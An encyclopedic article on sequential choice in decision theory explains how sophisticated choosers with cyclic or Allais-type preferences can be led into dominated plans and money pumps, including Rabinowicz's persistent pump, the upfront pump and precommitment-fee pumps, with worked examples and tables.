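# Money pumps against sophisticated choosers: how dynamic inconsistency leads to dominated plans

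## Sequential choice, sophisticated choosers and dominated plans

Sequential choice, or dynamic choice, is choice in which a person makes a series of decisions, often learning something between them. It is a topic in decision theory, the study of how people should choose given what they want and how likely they think each outcome is. A person may choose sensibly in any single decision and still do badly over a series, because her ranking of two options can change between planning and acting. If she prefers X to Y now but knows that she will prefer Y to X at a later choice point, she faces a preference reversal. Such reversals can result from impatience, or from attitudes to risk that depart from expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty.

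A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will choose later, including any reversals in her preferences, and takes the best option given those predictions. Her plan, which many authors call a strategy, specifies what to do at every choice point she may reach. Foresight spares her many losses, but in some decision problems she still settles on a plan that leaves her worse off than another available plan, whatever happens. For instance, she may pay to get rid of an option that she could have turned down for free. Decision theorists disagree about whether such a loss shows that her preferences were irrational.

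### Prospects, expected utility and independence

A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes. A ticket that pays $3 million if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, is a prospect, and so is $1 million for certain. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of expected utility theory, Gustafsson (2022) takes the description of a final outcome to include everything the agent cares about, which may include discomfort or humiliation as well as money.

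Under expected utility theory a number u(x), the utility of outcome x, measures how much the chooser wants it, and she ranks prospects by the sum

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. She prefers whichever prospect has the larger sum. Utility need not rise in step with money. Someone to whom the first million matters much more than the next two can prefer $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million without any breach of the theory.

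The theory follows from four axioms about preference. Completeness means that she can compare any two prospects. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Continuity rules out outcomes that count for infinitely more than others. The fourth axiom, independence, matters most for sophisticated choosers. It means that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to a lottery that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise.

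Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains the appeal of the axiom with a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, the chooser gets C whatever she has decided. If it lands heads, she faces a plain choice between A and B, and it is hard to see why the C she did not get should affect what she picks.

Many people's preferences nevertheless violate the axiom. Gustafsson gives a simple case, adapted from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and related to a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. A chooser prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she may get nothing either way and might as well try for the bigger prize. But the second pair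 of options is just the first pair, each mixed with a one-in-three chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires that u($1M) be greater than ½u($3M). The second requires that ⅓u($3M) be greater than ⅔u($1M), which means that ½u($3M) is greater than u($1M).

### Decision trees

Theorists draw sequential choice problems as trees. A square marks a choice node, where the chooser picks a branch, and a circle marks a chance node, where chance determines the branch and each branch has a probability. The tips of the tree represent outcomes.

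The preferences about millions can be put into such a tree. It opens with a chance node. With probability one-third, the chooser gets nothing and the problem ends. With probability two-thirds, she reaches a choice node, where she takes either $1 million for certain or an even chance of $3 million. At the outset, she can work out the odds for each plan by multiplying along the branches. The plan to take the certain million gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The plan to gamble gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million, because two-thirds times one-half is one-third. So at the outset she prefers the plan to gamble. But if she reaches the choice node, the opening risk has passed, and she prefers the certain million to an even chance of $3 million.

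She ranks prospects in the same order throughout. Her ranking of the plans reverses because each plan amounts to a different prospect once the opening chance move is over.

The reversal depends on the assumption that only what lies ahead of the choice node matters to her choice there. Under this principle, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, whether an option at a choice node is rational does not depend on any part of the tree that she can no longer reach from there. Other authors call much the same principle consequentialism, which is also the name of an unrelated doctrine in ethics.

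A chooser who maximises expected utility can respect separability and never face a reversal of this kind. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, shows why by writing expected utility as a sum over branches. In the tree above, the expected utility of a plan is one-third of the utility of getting nothing, plus two-thirds of the expected utility of whatever she takes at the choice node. The option that maximises the second term also maximises the sum, so the best plan at the outset contains the best choice at the node, provided she updates her probabilities in the standard way as she learns which branch she is on. The argument does not hold if her valuation of a prospect is not a sum of this form.

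### Four ways of choosing

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) described what he believed was a new problem for economics, using a model without risk. His consumer spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and gives less weight to consumption the later it comes. Strotz proved that if she keeps reconsidering, she will confirm her original plan only if she discounts all future dates at one constant rate. At a constant rate, the weight of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same whether she evaluates them in 1956 or in 1957. If she gives extra weight to the immediate future, that relative weight changes, and the saving she plans for next month looks less attractive once the month arrives.

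A consumer who overlooks this is, in Strotz's terms, a spendthrift. One who notices it can precommit by closing off future options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz did this himself when he took his annual salary over twelve months rather than nine and gave up the interest. If she cannot bind herself, she can plan consistently by rejecting every plan she will not follow through on and choosing the best of those that remain.

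Robert Pollak in 1968 and Peter Hammond in 1976 developed the analysis and helped establish its vocabulary. Edward McClennen, who credits Strotz with the distinction between myopic and sophisticated choice, added resolute choice and defended it at length in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Some authors use "myopic" and "naive" interchangeably. Gustafsson distinguishes them, which gives four ways of choosing: myopic, naive, sophisticated and resolute.

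Hammond's own example, as Lotito presents it, is simple enough to work through for all four. A person is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. At the first choice node she can refuse it or take it. If she takes it, she reaches a second choice node, where she can stop while the drug is still harmless or carry on and become an addict. At the outset she would most like to take the drug and stop, would next like to refuse it, and least wants to become an addict. But by the second node, taking the drug has changed her preferences, and she prefers carrying on to stopping.

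A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were her last. Taking the drug looks better than refusing it, so she takes it. At the later node, carrying on looks better than stopping, so she carries on and ends up an addict.

A naive chooser does compare all three plans. She sees that taking the drug and then stopping is the best, and starts on that plan without asking whether she will keep to it. At the later node she drops it, and she too becomes an addict.

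Myopic and naive choosers choose differently in decision trees where a first step makes sense only because of what follows. For example, someone may have to swap a good thing for a poor one in order to exchange the poor one later for something excellent. A myopic chooser refuses the first swap, while a naive one accepts it.

A sophisticated chooser reasons backward from the later node. She predicts that if she takes the drug she will carry on, so she rules out "take it and stop". That leaves addiction and abstinence, and she refuses the drug. A resolute chooser also predicts that she will want to carry on, but she adopts the plan to take the drug and stop, and at the later node she stops despite that preference. Of the four choosers, only she gets the outcome they all ranked highest at the outset.

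A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction, solving a decision tree from its last choices to its first. She finds what she would pick at each final choice node, replaces that node with the result, and repeats the step one stage earlier until she reaches the root. The method relies on separability, since she solves each later part of the tree without looking at the rest. It also requires her to trust her later self to choose rationally, and critics contest that trust at nodes she could reach only through an earlier mistake. In practice, backward induction takes less work than resolute choice, which requires comparing whole plans, because even a medium-sized tree can contain a great many plans.

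Resolute choice puzzles many theorists because the chooser appears to act against her current preference. Its defenders mostly have in mind people with stable tastes but attitudes to risk that violate independence, like the chooser with the millions. She is resolute if she takes the gamble at the choice node because that was the better plan at the outset.

### Dominated plans

In Hammond's tree the sophisticated chooser gets her second choice, which is to abstain from the drug. She misses its pleasure, but abstaining is a different kind of life, not harmless use of the drug with something subtracted. With different labels on the same tree, the second choice can be just a lesser version of the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of Ulysses' voyage past the Sirens. Ulysses can have his crew tie him to the mast, which brings him home to Ithaca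 with some humiliation, or he can sail unbound and choose later between staying on the Sirens' island for good and sailing on to Ithaca with his dignity intact. He would most like to sail unbound and get home, but he foresees that the song will make him want to stay, so he has himself tied up.

Ulysses gets a worse version of the outcome he most wanted. Gustafsson calls this a souring, meaning a prospect that is the same as the original except that it is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about, such as including a fee. Ulysses carries out a soured version of a plan in the decision tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers conclude he is rational at the first node but not over the voyage as a whole.

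When a decision tree includes chance events, decision theorists distinguish two ways in which one plan can dominate another. Three plans whose payoffs depend on one toss of a fair coin illustrate the difference.

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| P | $10 | $5 |
| Q | $9 | $4 |
| R | $4 | $9 |

P statewise dominates Q because Q pays a dollar less than P in both states of the world. A state of the world settles everything the chooser is uncertain about except her own choices. Jaffray's definition is slightly wider, since he also counts a plan as dominated if it ties with its rival in some states and does worse in the others.

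P stochastically dominates R but does not statewise dominate it, because R pays more if the coin lands tails. P gives an even chance of $10 or $5, while R gives an even chance of $9 or $4. So for every sum of money, P gives at least as good a chance of receiving that much or more, and for some sums a better one. A person who has chosen R can still be glad of it if the coin lands tails. Calling her choice a mistake therefore requires the premise that only the probabilities of the payoffs matter, and not which events they are tied to. Criticizing a person who has chosen Q does not require this premise, since she does worse whichever way the coin lands.

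Both sides of the dispute over expected utility mostly accept both kinds of dominance. Gustafsson points out that Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends Allais-type preferences, accepts stochastic dominance as a requirement on preferences. Respecting dominance does not depend on being bold about risk either, because P has a better worst case than R at the same odds, however cautious the chooser is.

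A sophisticated chooser who respects dominance can still end up with a dominated plan. She picks the plan she likes best among those she predicts she would carry out, so none of those can dominate it. The plan that dominates hers must be one she ruled out because she predicts she would not carry it out. That plan is available in the sense that the tree contains it and only her own later choice would prevent it. Sailing home unbound is available to Ulysses in this sense.

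### What counts as a money pump

Authors use the term "money pump" for two different things, and whether a sophisticated chooser is open to one depends on which they mean.

On Jaffray's narrow definition, someone falls victim to a money pump when she pays a fee and returns to a position she was in before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives a typical case. Alex prefers a type A computer to a type B, a type B to a type C, and a type C to a type A, and he would pay a dollar each time to trade for the one he prefers. He owns a type C computer and has $100. Unexpected offers come one at a time, and he trades to B, then to A, then back to C. He now has the computer he began with and $97, and he could go through the same trades again.

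Gustafsson's definition is broader because the agent need not trade in a circle, as long as she ends up paying for something she could have kept for free. It is also stricter, because she must have known the whole decision problem in advance. Alex did not, and losing money to someone who knows more than you do need not be irrational. Gustafsson also separates money pumps from the larger class of dominated plans. An agent who picks a soured option when a better plan was available somewhere in the tree has followed a dominated plan, but she has been money-pumped only if she paid for what she would have had by refusing every offer, so that the exploiter takes her money without risking anything.

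Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, draws a related distinction between the standard money pump and a subtler one that works through the cost of precommitment. In a standard money pump, the agent accepts a series of trades, each attractive when offered, and ends up paying for something she could have kept. In a precommitment-fee pump, she pays to remove a later option that she could have declined for free. In Etchart-Vincent's examples, a member of a slimming club pays a subscription to be kept from eating, and a drinker who throws out all his bottles may get a reputation for being a poor host.

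Paying a single fee of this kind does not return the chooser to an earlier position, so it is not a money pump by Jaffray's definition, though it can be one by Gustafsson's. Jaffray treats immunity to money pumps as a modest goal and avoiding dominated plans as a harder one. He describes a chooser who, at each node, makes only moves that belong to some undominated plan. She never falls into a pump in his sense, but in one of his trees she picks moves from different undominated plans, and together they form a dominated plan.

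Ulysses would fit the pattern of a precommitment-fee pump if his crew charged him for the rope. But the song changes what he wants, and a loss caused by a change in preferences is no evidence against either the old preferences or the new ones. Gustafsson's cases therefore hold the agent's preferences fixed, so any loss must come from the structure of those preferences, as it would for the chooser with the millions.

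### Two senses of dynamic consistency

Lotito writes that a sophisticated chooser avoids violating dynamic consistency, while Etchart-Vincent writes that she may violate it. They use "dynamic consistency" to mean different things, so they do not disagree about what she does.

In Lotito's usage, a person is consistent if she does what she planned to do. A sophisticated chooser is always consistent in this sense, because she adopts only plans she predicts she will carry out. Etchart-Vincent calls this behavioural consistency and regards it as weaker than dynamic consistency, which requires the chooser to act on the plan that was best at the outset. Under Jaffray's similar definition, the agent must still consider it optimal at every node to continue with the originally optimal plan.

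Etchart-Vincent also proposes a test, since behaviour does not reveal which plan someone merely thought best. In the test, the tree is redrawn so that the chooser must make every decision before any chance event occurs. If she chooses differently in the two trees, she is dynamically inconsistent. The chooser with the millions is inconsistent in this way, because she takes the gamble if she must commit in advance, but the certain million if she can choose at the node. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this, plans from the start to take the million, and does so, which makes her behaviourally consistent but still dynamically inconsistent.

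According to a theorem that goes back to Hammond and that Etchart-Vincent restates, someone whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, who respects separability, and who multiplies probabilities along the branches of a tree in the ordinary way is dynamically consistent, in the stronger sense, if and only if her preferences satisfy the independence axiom. Anyone who violates independence must therefore give up dynamic consistency or one of the other conditions. A sophisticated chooser keeps separability and gives up dynamic consistency, and a resolute chooser does the opposite. A few theorists, including Uzi Segal, have instead explored denying that a two-stage lottery is equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities.

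Dynamic inconsistency can be hard to detect from a person's choices. Lotito observes that in simple trees built from Allais's lotteries, a sophisticated chooser behaves just as an expected-utility maximiser would, even though her preferences between the same lotteries in one-off choices violate the theory. The two differ when somebody offers, before the chance event, to bind them to the gamble. An expected-utility maximiser who would take the certain million at the node would not pay for this. The sophisticated chooser would, because she prefers the plan to gamble but knows that she will not carry it out unless she is bound to it.

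## Cyclic preferences: the money pump that foresight stops and the one it does not

The oldest money pump involves no lotteries. It exploits a person whose preferences are cyclic, as Alex's are among computers, and so violate transitivity rather than independence. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) introduced it in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* with the example of Mr. S., who is offered a choice of three posts by a cynical department head.

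| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

Mr. S. prefers A to B because the higher rank is worth more to him than $500, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because the salary difference between them is $1,000, which outweighs rank.

Davidson and his co-authors used the case mainly to argue that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally, since whichever post he picks, he prefers another. They then described how he could be exploited, but left the story unfinished. Mr. S. pays $25 to swap C for B and another $25 to swap B for A. As he walks away satisfied, the department head remembers that Mr. S. would rather have C than A. Davidson and his co-authors credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation.

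In Gustafsson's version, a dean gives the candidate contract A, then charges her $20 to replace it with C, $20 to replace C with B, and $20 to replace B with A. She ends up with the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean is ready to offer her C again.

A person can have cyclic preferences without being obviously confused. In another of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in each case prefers the cup with less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers the cup with three. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz traces many cycles to the habit of comparing options two at a time in several respects. In his example, there are 100 options and 100 respects. Each option beats the one before it in 99 respects, and the first beats the last in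 99 as well. Anyone who judges by the majority of respects will prefer each option to the one before it and the first to the last.

### The standard pump

The dean's scheme forms a decision tree with three choice nodes. The argument needs only one fee, so we can assume that the first two trades are free and the dean charges only for the last. A− is contract A minus that fee, a souring of A. The fee is small enough that the candidate still prefers A− to B, and she prefers C to A− just as she prefers C to A. Her preferences stay the same throughout.

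| Node | She holds | The dean offers | If she declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | She keeps A and the trading ends |
| 2 | C | B | She keeps C and the trading ends |
| 3 | B | A− | She keeps B and the trading ends |

A myopic chooser accepts every offer, because each time she prefers the new contract to the one she holds. She ends up with A−, although she could have kept A by declining the first trade.

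A naive chooser does no better. She compares the results of all the plans at once, and none of A, A−, B and C is best, because she prefers some other result to each. Gustafsson therefore gives her a more lenient rule, under which she may choose an option unless another available option is better than it and better than everything it beats. The rule excludes A−, because A is better than both A− and B, the only option A− beats. It permits A, B and C, so she may plan to get B and make the first two trades. At node 3, only B and A− are left, and since she prefers A−, she drops her plan and pays.

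### Foresight stops the standard pump

A sophisticated chooser who knows the whole tree reasons backward from node 3. She prefers A− to B, so she predicts that she would accept the last trade. At node 2, accepting B would thus leave her with A−, while declining would leave her with C, which she prefers, so she would decline. At node 1, accepting the trade means ending up with C and declining it means keeping A. She prefers C to A, so she accepts. She makes one free trade, stops, and has lost nothing. If the dean charged $20 for every trade, as in the story, she would pay $20 once, for a contract that she prefers to A even at that price.

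Rabinowicz shows that this holds for pumps of the same form with any number of options and rounds. The chooser can guarantee that she keeps what she has by declining the first offer. She accepts it only if she correctly predicts that the trading will end in a result she prefers to what she has. So she never ends up with something she likes less than what she started with.

Many philosophers concluded that foresight defeats the money pump. Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that someone who sees what the exploiter plans can refuse to deal, since he "need not act as if he wore blinders". McClennen used backward induction to make the argument in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, and held that money pumps work only against myopic choosers. Rabinowicz himself argued in 1995 that a sophisticated chooser avoids being pumped.

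### An exploiter who repeats his offers

In the autumn of 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that a sophisticated chooser does not escape. In the standard tree, the dean gives up as soon as the chooser declines an offer. Rabinowicz's exploiter instead makes offers at exactly three stages, and if she declines one, he repeats it at the next stage. His offer depends only on what she holds: C if she holds A, B if she holds C, and A− if she holds B.

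At the third stage she accepts whatever he offers, since she prefers it to what she holds and no further offers will come.

At the second stage she holds either C or A. If she holds C, accepting B would lead to A− at the third stage, while declining would bring a second offer of B, which she would accept. She prefers A− to B, so she accepts B now. If she still holds A, accepting C would lead to B, while declining would lead to C one stage later. She prefers B to C, so she accepts C now.

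At the first stage, accepting C would therefore lead to A−, and declining it would lead to B. She prefers A− to B, so she accepts, makes all three trades, and ends up paying for the contract she started with. Declining every offer would have left her with A, and that plan statewise dominates the one she carries out, because A is better than A− and the tree contains no chance events.

She foresees the loss but cannot prevent it by declining the first offer, because she predicts that she would accept the later ones. Rabinowicz proves that she trades at every stage, however long the scheme runs, provided the fees never outweigh her preferences. At each stage, one more trade moves her final holding one step further around the cycle, to something she prefers.

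### Trust in oneself after a mistake

The reasoning in the persistent pump depends on predictions about nodes a rational person would never reach. If accepting the first trade is rational, the chooser can reach the second stage still holding A only by having chosen irrationally. She would then have some evidence that she does not always choose rationally, so it is unclear why she should expect to do so from then on. Ken Binmore, Philip Pettit, Robert Sugden and others pressed this objection to backward induction in the 1980s, mostly when discussing games between several players.

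Gustafsson shows how such doubts can stop the pump. Suppose the chooser predicts that if she accepts the first trade, she will foolishly decline the next two offers and keep C. She also predicts that if she declines the first trade, she will choose sensibly afterwards and get B. She prefers B to C, so she declines, gets B, and pays nothing. Given these predictions, accepting the first trade would be irrational, so she predicts foolishness only after an irrational move. To rule out her predictions, one has to assume that she would stay rational, and keep trusting herself to be rational, even after acting irrationally.

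Rabinowicz answered in 2000 that in a short pump, a chooser who starts out firmly convinced of her own rationality can dismiss a wrong move as an isolated mistake. He added that in the standard pump, only the final node comes after a departure from backward induction, and there she has no later choices to predict. He took both remarks to cover the persistent pump too. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, points out that the second remark does not, because a chooser who declines the first offer still has two choices ahead of her. Also, not everyone is firmly convinced of her own rationality. Someone less sure of herself might lose confidence after one mistake, and would find it hard to dismiss two wrong refusals in a row as coincidence.

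Dougherty's own pump does not rely on backward induction. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, however much of each she has. A seller offers her three swaps in turn, each for a small fee: her vanilla for strawberry, her strawberry for chocolate, and her chocolate for vanilla. Because she starts with a pint of each flavour, he can offer every swap whether or not she has accepted the others. Whatever she does about the other two, each swap gives her a flavour she prefers to the one she gives up. So she accepts all three and ends up with the same three pints and less money.

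This argument covers fewer people. It would not work on Mr. S., who can hold only one post. Dougherty concedes that it also fails against someone whose preferences are cyclic over single pints but not once she has two or more. The argument also requires that the chooser's decision about one swap not influence her later choices. Dougherty thinks this is reasonable if her preferences stay fixed and she chooses only on the basis of them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, reply that a choice can also affect how rationally she chooses later, and that an irrational person might turn down a swap precisely because she prefers to accept it.

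John Cantwell proposed another way around backward induction. The chooser first picks one of three branches, then chooses between two contracts: A− or B on the first branch, B− or C on the second, and C− or A on the third. On every branch she takes the contract with the fee, although another branch offers the same contract without it, so she is certain to carry out a dominated plan. But if she started with A and finishes with C−, she has something she prefers to A, and the exploiter had to give up C to get his fee. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz conclude that nobody has clearly exploited her.

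### The upfront pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump reverses the order of the standard offers, and the dean now stops trading as soon as the candidate accepts an offer.

| Node | She holds | The dean offers | If she declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A− | She goes on to node 2 |
| 2 | A | B | She goes on to node 3 |
| 3 | A | C | She keeps A and the trading ends |

At node 1, the dean asks her to pay for a contract she already has. She accepts because she reasons backward from node 3, where she would swap A for C, which she prefers. Declining B at node 2 would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Declining to pay at node 1 would then leave her with B. She prefers A− to B, so she pays the fee and keeps A, which she could have kept for free by declining all three offers.

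She pays the fee to end the offers, so this is a precommitment-fee pump, like the one against Allais preferences.

With more offers, the dean can charge much more if, for any two neighbours in the circle, the candidate will pay one cent more for the one she prefers, however much both cost. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a series of offers that begins with A for $1,000,000.02. Each time she declines, the dean makes the next offer, which is B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, then A for $999,999.99, and so on. The last offer is C for one cent, and if she declines that too, she keeps A for nothing. By backward induction she accepts the first offer and pays more than a million dollars for a contract that was already hers. A similar series works on a circle with any number of options. The dean first asks for the fee and then offers the other options one after another.

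### Trees in which the prescribed choice is final

The upfront pump has an advantage over the persistent one, because the chooser never has to trust herself after an irrational move. At each node, backward induction prescribes accepting, which ends the problem. Decision theorists call such a problem BI-terminating, where "BI" stands for backward induction.

In such a problem, we need only the weaker assumption that the chooser is rational, and trusts herself to be rational, at every node she can reach without having made an irrational choice. The assumption doesn't cover her behavior at other nodes. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz use it to prove that she must pay.

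Suppose it is rational to decline the fee at node 1. Then she can reach node 2 without choosing irrationally, so she is still rational there. Suppose it is also rational to decline B at node 2. Then she would still be rational at node 3, where she would take C. She would foresee this at node 2, and since she prefers B to C, it cannot be rational to decline B. She would therefore take B at node 2. She would foresee that at node 1, and since she prefers A− to B, it cannot be rational to decline the fee. This contradicts the first supposition, so declining the fee is irrational.

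Someone might reply that paying the fee could also be irrational, which would leave her with no rational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answer that she may well expect to take B if she declines, and that paying is plainly rational given this expectation.

The same kind of proof fails for the persistent pump. Suppose it is rational to decline the first trade. Then she would end up with B. To reach a contradiction, one would have to show that accepting the trade would have led to something she prefers to B. But accepting may be irrational, and after an irrational move she may choose badly and end up with C. She prefers B to C, so no contradiction arises.

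In 2001, Rabinowicz maintained that nobody could exploit cyclic preferences in a BI-terminating problem. He already had a tree of that kind in which the chooser misses out on a free bonus, but an exploiter gains no money from a missed bonus. The upfront pump replaces the bonus with a fee. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) construct a pump against people who care whether the chances they face are known or unknown. They too avoid assuming that a person expects to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

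### Two ways to refuse the fee

The candidate might say that she prefers A− to B in general but does not want A− when she could have kept A for free. If A− in that case is a different and worse outcome, she can rationally decline the fee. Gustafsson objects that without some limit on how finely people may describe outcomes, no sequence of choices would count as irrational, since a suitable description would remove any inconsistency. He counts two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that it requires indifference between paying for A and paying for A when one could have kept it for free.

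Arif Ahmed suggested in 2017 that she could regulate herself by avoiding, wherever she can, any option that might lead to a result she would not have picked when choosing among all the plans at once. She would never have picked A− then, so she declines the fee. A resolute chooser would refuse all the trades by sticking to a plan, whereas she follows a general rule about which options to avoid. Gustafsson replies that the proof about the upfront pump applies to her too. If she declines and goes on choosing rationally, she ends up with B, which she likes less than A−.

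He also constructs a pump in which the rule does not help her. The candidate starts with a gamble, G, that gives her a one-in-three chance of each of the three contracts. A second minus sign marks a second small fee, and the fees are again too small to change her preferences between different contracts.

| What happens | Event 1 (⅓) | Event 2 (⅓) | Event 3 (⅓) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps G | A | B | C |
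| She pays one fee at the start | A− | B− | C− |
| She declines, then trades after the event | C−− | A−− | B−− |

The dean first offers to let her keep the gamble for one fee, with no further offers. If she declines, he waits until she knows which contract she has won and then offers, for two fees, to exchange it for the one she prefers to it. She would accept whichever contract she had won, so declining the first offer gives her the last row of the table. She prefers to pay one fee, because the row above has the same odds of each contract with one fee instead of two.

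If she had been choosing among all the plans at once, she would have kept G for free rather than pick either of the other two rows. But she predicts that those two rows are the only results she can get. Since she must end up with one of them, Ahmed's rule forbids neither, and she pays the single fee. This leaves her worse off by that fee in all three events than if she had declined every offer.

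## Allais preferences: paying to be bound to a choice

Unlike cyclic preferences, the preferences in the Allais paradox are transitive. They violate only independence, and Buchak and others defend them as rational. A sophisticated chooser with these preferences refuses the first trade of the standard pump, but she will pay someone to bind her to a choice she could have made for free.

### The four lotteries

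The paradox consists of two choices between lotteries. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the four lotteries pay as follows.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 (1%) | Tickets 2–11 (10%) | Tickets 12–100 (89%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, for the same reasons as the chooser with the millions. They take certainty when they can have it and otherwise go for the bigger prize. Allais used prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) points out that people having these preferences doesn't settle whether the preferences are rational.

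Within each pair, the lotteries differ only on tickets 1 to 11, which together have an 11% chance of being drawn. If one of them is drawn, L1 and L3 both pay $1M, while L2 and L4 both give a 10/11 chance of $5M and otherwise nothing. The two pairs differ only in the prize on the other 89 tickets, which is the same for both lotteries in a pair. Independence therefore rules out preferring L1 to L2 and also L4 to L3.

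No assignment of utilities fits both preferences either. If the utility of $0 is zero, the first preference requires 0.11u($1M) to be greater than 0.10u($5M), since the 89% chance of $1M adds the same amount to both sides. The second preference requires 0.11u($1M) to be less than 0.10u($5M).

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Rank-dependent theories allow both preferences by letting the weight of an outcome depend on how it ranks among the others. The economist John Quiggin proposed such a theory in 1982 to describe how people choose. Buchak defends a version of it, risk-weighted expected utility, as an account of how people may rationally choose.

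To apply her formula, list the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The value of the lottery is

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The chooser counts the worst outcome in full, since she is sure to get at least that. She then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is her chance of getting it. The risk function r never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement that she has an even chance of getting counts for only a quarter of its utility, so she avoids risk even if her utility is linear in money.

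Suppose that r(p) = p², u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 1 and u($5M) = 2. Suppose also that utility is linear in money up to $1M, so losing a dollar from a sure million lowers her utility by one-millionth of a unit.

| Lottery | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| L3 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| L4 | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

L1 beats L2 and L4 beats L3, as in the paradox.

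If she learns that one of tickets 1 to 11 was drawn, but not which one, she chooses between $1M for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5M. The $1M is still worth 1. The gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she now prefers to gamble.

Compared with taking $1M, she gains one unit of utility if the gamble succeeds and loses one if it fails. Before the draw, success has a probability of 10% and a weight of 0.01, while failure has a probability of 1% and a weight of 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. The possible loss therefore counts about twice as much as the possible gain, and she prefers the $1M. Once the draw has narrowed to eleven tickets, success has a weight of about 0.83 and failure about 0.17, so she prefers the gamble, even though success is still ten times as likely as failure. An exploiter can use this reversal.

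### The standard pump

Suppose she holds L2. Before the draw, an exploiter offers her L1 in exchange for L2 and $1,000. If the draw then produces one of tickets 1 to 11, he tells her so without naming the ticket, and offers her a 10/11 chance of $5M, settled by that same ticket, in exchange for her $1M and another $1,000.

A myopic chooser accepts both offers because each gives her something she prefers to what she holds. A naive chooser compares plans and prefers the one in which she makes the first swap and then keeps the million, which she values at 0.999. She makes the first swap, but if the second offer comes, she abandons her plan and gambles.

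| Ticket | If she keeps L2 | If she accepts both offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | −$2,000 |
| 2–11 | $5M | $4,998,000 |
| 12–100 | $1M | $999,000 |

She has paid to end up with the lottery she started with. On tickets 12 to 100 the second offer never comes, but she has still paid $1,000 to exchange one lottery for another when both would give her $1M. The plan to keep L2 statewise dominates the plan to accept both offers.

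A sophisticated chooser considers the second offer first. She predicts that she would accept it, so accepting the first swap would lead her to the right-hand column of the table. Refusing the first swap leaves her with the middle column, which she prefers, so she refuses. She would refuse even if the first swap were free, because on tickets 1 to 11 she would still pay for the second.

She ends up with L2, although she would have preferred L1 less $1,000. But nobody has exploited her, and L1 less the fee does not dominate L2, since L2 pays more on every ticket except ticket 1.

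### The precommitment-fee pump

Now suppose she starts with L1, a sure $1M. She knows that if the draw produces one of tickets 1 to 11, someone will offer to swap her million for the 10/11 chance of $5M at no charge. Before the draw, the exploiter offers to have that swap withdrawn for $9,000.

Reasoning backward again, she sees that if she does not pay and gets the chance to swap, she will take it, because she will then value the gamble at 1.65 and the million at 1. So not paying amounts to holding L2. Her three plans have the following payoffs.

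| Plan | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Value before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't pay, and decline the swap | $1M | $1M | $1M | 1 |
| Pay $9,000 | $991,000 | $991,000 | $991,000 | 0.991 |
| Don't pay, and accept the swap | $0 | $5M | $1M | 0.9901 |

She likes the first plan best but predicts she would not carry it out. She would rather pay than follow the remaining plan, so she gives up $9,000 to prevent an offer that she could have declined for free. The first plan statewise dominates the one she chooses, because it pays $9,000 more on every ticket.

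She will pay any fee below $9,900. A fee of f dollars leaves her with a sure prospect worth 1 − f/1,000,000, which is greater than 0.9901 when f is below that amount.

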